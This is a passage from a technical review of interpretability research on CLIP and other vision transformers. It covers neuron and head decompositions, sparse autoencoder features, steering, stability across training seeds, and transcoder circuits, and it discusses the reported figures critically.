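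ViT-H improved by only 6 points. It seems to have trouble recognising the birds themselves, which removing the background would do little to fix. It correctly classified just 69.8% of waterbirds on water before the ablation and 62.3% afterwards.

### Following a neuron through later heads

Gandelsman and colleagues named indirect effects as a limit of this work, and in 2024 they went after some of them in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. MLP neurons have almost no direct effect. Removing one and watching the output isn't much better, because many neurons encode the same thing and the others make up for the loss. So the researchers calculated what a neuron adds to the output by way of the attention heads in later layers, which they call its second-order effect:

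$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big)$$

In the first bracket, $p$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on token $i$, and $a$ is the attention from the class token to token $i$ in a later head. The second bracket contains only model weights. There, $w$ is what the neuron writes into the residual stream, and the other two matrices map it through the head and into the joint space. The neuron therefore has one fixed direction for each later head, and the image determines only how much each direction contributes.

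Most of the experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers. The effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Large effects were also rare. When the researchers kept a neuron's effect for the images where it was strongest, fewer than 2% of the total, and replaced it with its average for the rest, the model lost little accuracy. The model also kept almost all of its accuracy when each neuron's effect was reduced to a single direction, scaled by a strength that depends on the image, even though a neuron could in principle push the output in a different direction for every image.

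For layer 9, the paper compares this with ordinary indirect effects:

| Layer 9 of ViT-B-32 | Second-order effects | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy after averaging out the whole layer | 29.6% | 52.3% |
| Variance explained by one direction per neuron | 48.2% | 11.0% |

Gandelsman and colleagues take the lower accuracy in the first column as evidence that their method uncovers functions that self-repair hides. This is partly true by construction, because later layers cannot compensate when a term is subtracted from the final sum. The 29.6% figure therefore reflects how much of the output came by this route, not how badly the model would do without those neurons.

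A weighted sum of text vectors can approximate a single direction in the joint space, and with 128 texts per neuron the model came close to its original accuracy. That is too many texts to take in for one neuron, so in practice people look at the top few. Many neurons are polysemantic. For example, the top common words for neuron 2914 in layer 9 include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it has the largest effect show both cars and boats.

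The researchers used these mixtures to fool the model. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they collected words linked to deer through the relevant neurons, had a language model write captions combining those words with a dog, and gave the captions to an image generator. CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 generated images, compared with 3.3 when the researchers chose words only by their similarity to the difference between the class names in the joint space. For the other four pairs of classes, only 5 to 8 images per 100 succeeded, which was still more than with any baseline. Heatmaps built from 200 neurons also outlined objects slightly better than the 2023 method did on the same model (59.0 mIoU against 58.1).

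This answers the objection about indirect effects for only one route. The formula leaves out a neuron's effects on where later heads attend and whether later neurons activate. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies a similar analysis to CLIP's ResNets, which end in an attention layer. It splits each neuron's effect by attention head, and 64 texts reconstruct these neuron-head pairs better than they reconstruct whole neurons.

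### Vision transformers without a text encoder

Most vision transformers have no text encoder to compare their parts with. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, borrowed CLIP's. Their first program walks backwards through a model's computation and splits the output into contributions until it reaches a nonlinear step, so nobody has to derive the formula again for each architecture. Their second learns a linear map $f_i$ for each component, from the model's own space into CLIP's, by minimising

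$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^{\top}f_i-I\rVert_F$$

The first term is small when the sum of the translated contributions points in the same direction as CLIP's vector for the same image. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation, because a map that stretched some directions and shrank others could make a shape component look like a texture component.

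The translation is rough. DeiT, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet, has its own vectors for the 1,000 classes, so TextSpan can describe its components without CLIP. Only 18.5% of the top ten descriptions after translation exactly matched these direct descriptions, compared with 8% with a single shared map. Exact matching among 1,000 classes is a strict test, but this match rate is weak evidence for the description of any one component.

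Balasubramanian and colleagues found that several components often share a feature and that one component may encode several, so they score every component for every feature instead of relying on component names. On a cleaned-up version of Waterbirds, they took the ten components in each model with the highest scores for location relative to their scores for birds, and replaced each one's output with its average. Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models, from 50.7% to 74.4% for CLIP and from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO, a model trained without labels.

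The last few layers dominate in only some of the vision transformers tested. Ablating them quickly brought accuracy to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, which were both trained on datasets other than ImageNet. In the four models trained on ImageNet, accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were ablated.

### How reliable are the head labels?

Gandelsman and colleagues said in 2023 that not every head has a clear role. This may be because some heads have no role, because the pool of sentences lacks the right descriptions, or because several heads make sense only together. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to label the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models. They then checked by hand whether each head's top five TextSpan descriptions fitted its label. At least three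 did for 14.5% to 56.2% of heads, depending on the model.

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) repeated the exercise with three language models as judges, and counted a description only if all three agreed that it fitted. All five descriptions fitted for 32.8% of heads in the best model and for 16.7% to 27.1% in the others. Their figures add up to 62.6% to 84.4% of heads with at least three fitting descriptions, far above the hand-checked numbers for the same six models. Some of the 2025 labels, such as "Objects" and "Descriptive", are broad enough to fit many sentences. The percentage of heads counted as interpretable therefore depends heavily on who writes the labels and who judges them.

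Tests on the model's behaviour are more persuasive. When Madasu and colleagues disabled the location heads of a ViT-B-16, its accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken fell from 22.81% to 14.09%, while disabling heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Disabling the heads with the most consistent descriptions also harmed performance more than disabling the same number of random heads, though the difference was smaller in larger models.

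Basile and colleagues compared each head's output on ImageNet with its output on 13 other datasets. The counting head in ViT-L was highly active on datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers. A head for shades of grey behaved very differently on ImageNet photographs and on black-and-white sketches of the same classes. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) later found specialised heads in models that generate text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to separate text-reading heads from object-reading ones in five CLIP vision transformers. Suppressing the text-reading heads made the models harder to fool with written words.

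## Sparse features and circuits in vision transformers

A single attention head or neuron may do several jobs, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for better units of analysis in the activations. In 2024, Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas used SAEs to extract features from CLIP's image encoder, and Daujotas altered generated pictures by changing those features. PatchSAE, from the same year, located each feature on particular patches of an image.

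### Prisma and the density of CLIP's features

Joseph and Nanda announced the Prisma toolkit in 2024. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger version, with one interface for reading and overwriting activations in more than 75 vision and video transformers. It also includes tools for tracing circuits, transcoders for CLIP, and more than 80 trained SAEs, which cover every layer of a CLIP model and a DINO model.

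The CLIP model is a ViT-B/32, which splits each image into 49 patches and adds a class token. Each SAE describes a token's 768 activation values with a dictionary of 49,152 features, 64 times as many. Joseph and colleagues trained the SAEs on one pass through ImageNet. Some SAEs cover all tokens, while others cover only the class token or only the patches.

These SAEs activate about 500 or more features per patch (their L0), compared with 12 to 74 per token for SAEs on the language model GPT-2 Small. In some middle layers, L0 is around 2,000. A description of one patch with 500 entries is too long for a person to read, so it matters why L0 is so high.

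Joseph and colleagues offer four possible explanations. First, images may contain more information than text. Second, patches may be too coarse a unit. The model has about 50 patches, while GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens, roughly 20 times as many. Dividing 500 active features by 20 gives a more reasonable 25, but this makes the large assumption that an image contains about as much information as 1,024 tokens of text. Third, the class token and the patches may need different treatment. The class token has about 40 active features after the first layer and almost 1,200 after the last, an expected increase because it starts out identical for every image. Fourth, the training methods come from language models and may not suit images well.

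Tuning also accounts for some of the density. The SAE for the patches in layer 10 used only 89 features per patch and explained 72% of the variance, while those for layers 9 and 11 used more than 800 and explained 99%. Sparser descriptions of CLIP are therefore possible, but they explain less of the variance. When Joseph and colleagues allowed only 64 or 128 active features, many features were still polysemantic.

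They also found that replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowered CLIP's classification loss, even though the reconstruction leaves information out. They suggest that the SAE removes noise, but the effect is tiny. The largest drop in their CLIP results is from 6.7622 to 6.7578, at the class token after the last layer. Setting that layer's activations to zero raises the loss to 6.9086, about what a model would get by giving all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability. The drop is 3% of that increase. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, tested a denser last-layer SAE from the same collection, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5%.

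### Turning features up and down

A companion study tested what the features do to CLIP's output. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, compared each image vector with the vectors of 5,000 words and converted the similarities into probabilities. They then set one feature to a fixed strength on every patch, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how the probabilities changed. They define the feature's steerability as

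$$S_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{w}\big(q_{n,w}-p_{n,w}\big)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of images, and $p_{n,w}$ and $q_{n,w}$ are the probabilities of word $w$ for image $n$ before and after the change. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1.

In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features counted as steerable at a threshold of 0.1. Turning up the "dragon" feature moves all the probability to "dragon", while turning up the "apache" feature spreads it over helicopter words such as "aircraft" and "rescue". The score does not measure whether the words are related, so a feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would also pass.

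Joseph and colleagues then sampled a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons in the last layer. The features could steer CLIP toward about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the neurons toward about 50. But these "neurons" are the 768 entries of the residual stream vector, so the sample contained roughly 12,000 features and only 192 neurons. With 64 times as many units, the features reached 11 times as many words. The features may have done better mostly because there were more of them, so a comparison with 12,000 random directions would be fairer.

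The ablation experiments have better controls. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, CLIP labels each person as male or female, and blond hair misleads it. On Waterbirds, the background misleads it. For each layer, the researchers found the features that were more active when the misleading cue was present, and set them to zero. Under a strict rule, they chose the set of features whose removal raised both overall and worst-group accuracy on validation images. Under a relaxed rule, accuracy on the other groups could fall by up to 4% if worst-group accuracy rose.

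| Best worst-group accuracy in any layer (%) | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 77.78 | 77.78 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| Random SAE features | 77.78 | 78.89 | 22.43 | 22.59 |
| Selected neurons | 78.89 | 80.56 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| Selected SAE features | 81.11 | 86.67 | 24.61 | 36.6 |

The selected features beat both controls in every column, but the strict gains are small. CelebA's worst-group scores change in steps of 0.56 points, which implies a group of 180 images, so the rise from 77.78% to 81.11% means six more images were classified correctly. The 81.11% is also the best result from five kinds of SAE across twelve layers. On Waterbirds, even the relaxed result is well below the 50% expected from guessing. The model's accuracy before ablation is also far lower than that of the models in which Gandelsman and colleagues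 averaged out location heads, so the results don't show which method works better.

The study also claims state-of-the-art defence against typographic attacks. The researchers suppressed 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, that were more active when an image had a word written on it. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. The earlier defence, Defense-Prefix, adds a learned token before the class name and does not change the image encoder.

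| Accuracy on attacked images | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features suppressed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Used alone, the SAE method outperforms the other method on only one of the three benchmarks, by one point. Combining the two works at least as well as either method on every benchmark, but clearly better than both only on the last. Still, suppressing 1% of the features raised accuracy on that benchmark from 0.54 to 0.79, which is good evidence that CLIP's mistakes depend on what those features encode.

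### Are these the model's own units?

A feature can affect a model's output even if its label is wrong. Stevens and colleagues (2025) test a feature's label by editing the feature and measuring whether the effect fits. For example, if a feature represents sand, suppressing it should lower the score for "beach" and leave the score for "forest" roughly unchanged.

Passing this test doesn't show that the feature belongs to the model, because another SAE trained on the same activations with a different random seed might divide them up differently, and its features might also pass. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) retrained SAEs on DINOv2, changing only the random seed, then matched features across runs by direction and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The paper interprets this, as a first approximation, as half the features surviving, although the same average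 could result if most features partly changed direction.

Their remedy was a constrained SAE whose features hardly changed between runs. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced that stability to every run starting from the same dictionary, which meant the features matched perfectly before training. When the runs started from different dictionaries, the constraint gave no advantage.

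Features that an SAE uses often are more consistent between training runs. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs on the output vectors of SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP. The average similarity between runs was only 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 among the 512 most used, which account for about 99% of the total activation. Rare features such as "yaks" can be interpretable and still be missing from the next run, which can be a problem for safety work on rare behaviours.

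Two features can also point the same way but activate on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore removed a feature, separately removed its closest match from another run, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

| Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Active per token | Pairs that passed |
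|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the agreement is not due to chance. Replacing a feature with a combination of several features from the other run hardly raised the totals, which suggests that the second SAE had not just split the feature into parts. The densest SAEs did worst, and doubling the dictionary's width in layer 11 of DINOv2 lowered the share from 70% to 41%. If this pattern holds, Prisma's SAEs would do badly, because they are dense and have 49,152 features. However, Li did not test CLIP and trained each SAE on only 4,000 images.

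Qin and colleagues also object that SAEs lose the connection between pictures and words. They rely on a finding by Papadimitriou and colleagues, whose SAEs covered image and text vectors from four models, that most features were active almost exclusively for one or the other. Papadimitriou and colleagues offer a partial answer. Image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the joint space, so an SAE that keeps only the strongest features may select a feature for images and never for text, even if the feature's direction has little to do with that separation. The SAE can then have two "surfboard" features with similar directions, one for images and one for text. The objection is also weaker against Prisma's SAEs, because no text passes through the layers they describe.

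Qin and colleagues' alternative, Sparse CLIP, makes the model sparse during training. They widen the output of a ViT-L/14 from 768 to 55,296 numbers, set negative values to zero, and train with CLIP's usual contrastive loss on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, with no reconstruction step. Under 1% of these output features are active for a given input. Most features respond to both images and text, so the words that activate a feature most can serve as its name. One feature's name changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham" during training.

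Sparse CLIP scored 77.1% on ImageNet, against 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data, but averaged slightly higher over six such benchmarks (75.6% against 75.1%). It was worse at matching images with captions, ranking a correct caption first for 59.9% of images, against 62.7% for the ordinary CLIP. On an automatic measure of how similar a feature's images are, the two versions of Sparse CLIP scored 0.549 and 0.559, against 0.519 for Prisma's SAE, but Sparse CLIP is a large model and Prisma's SAE is on a small one. Sparse CLIP's wider output layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which may account for some of its performance. Because Sparse CLIP is a new model, it cannot explain the CLIP models already in use. Only its output is sparse, so the layers that compute "David Beckham" are as hard to interpret as before.

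### From features to circuits

To explain those layers, researchers have to connect features across them. The residual replacement model (NeurIPS 2025) replaces a vision transformer's computations with SAE features of the residual stream and links each layer's features to those of the next. The resulting circuit is far smaller than one that traces every attention head and MLP.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replace only the MLPs. An ordinary transcoder works within one layer, whereas a cross-layer transcoder also uses the features of all earlier layers to predict an MLP's output:

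$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i=1}^{j} z_i\,W_{\text{dec}}^{i\to j}$$

Here $z_i$ holds the sparse features that an encoder extracts from the MLP input in layer $i$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{i\to j}$ turns them into a contribution to the MLP output in layer $j$. A model with 12 layers has 78 of these decoder matrices. Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to bring each $\hat y_j$ close to the real output. Because $\hat y_j$ is a sum of these contributions, the researchers can calculate how much each source layer adds.

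They trained these transcoders on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 with three image collections. Two of the three transcoder versions allowed at most 128 active features per token. The average $R^2$, the share of variance the transcoder explains, was mostly between 0.89 and 0.95. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures, the best version for ViT-B/32 reached at least 0.96 in the first and last layers but only about 0.86 around layers 7 to 9 (numbered from 0). ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into four times as many patches, was usually easier to reconstruct. This fits the suggestion that large patches are one reason for CLIP's high L0.

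A good fit in each layer does not guarantee a working model, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore ran ViT-B/32 with transcoders in place of its MLPs:

| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| All 12 MLPs replaced, class token only | 61.74 | 43.36 | 80.86 |
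| Last five MLPs replaced, all tokens | 62.08 | 43.10 | 80.44 |
| All 12 MLPs replaced, all tokens | 51.12 | 39.12 | 68.90 |

The class-token result is limited evidence for the transcoders because the original MLPs still process every patch, attention still brings the results to the class token, and the MLPs' direct effects matter little in CLIP anyway. The result for the last five layers is stronger, because there the transcoders handle the patches too. Replacing all the MLPs for all tokens lowers performance by more than 10 points on two of the three datasets, so the transcoders are not yet a substitute for the early MLPs. Ordinary transcoders did slightly better in this test, at 53.89%, 39.54% and 70.10%, but they don't provide the cross-layer version's breakdown by source layer.

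Most of each MLP's reconstructed output for patches comes from features of the same layer, while the output for the class token comes from features at many depths. To test this breakdown, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the last MLP and ranked the 12 source layers by their contribution for each image. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 80.56% with only the top four layers, about the same as the 80.54% with all 12, and fell to 74.94% when the top layer was removed.

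The finding that four layers are enough applies only to reconstructing one MLP's output; all 12 layers of CLIP, including attention, still run. On CIFAR-100, keeping four source layers lowered accuracy from 61.31% to 59.96%, almost as much as removing the top source layer did (59.68%). The real last MLP receives only its own input, so features from early layers may appear to contribute heavily because their information is still present in the residual stream.

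In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used ordinary transcoders to trace how CLIP gets from concrete features of an icon, such as fire, to an abstract word such as "angry". They found that adding noise to the strongest paths could cut the probability of the correct word about sevenfold.
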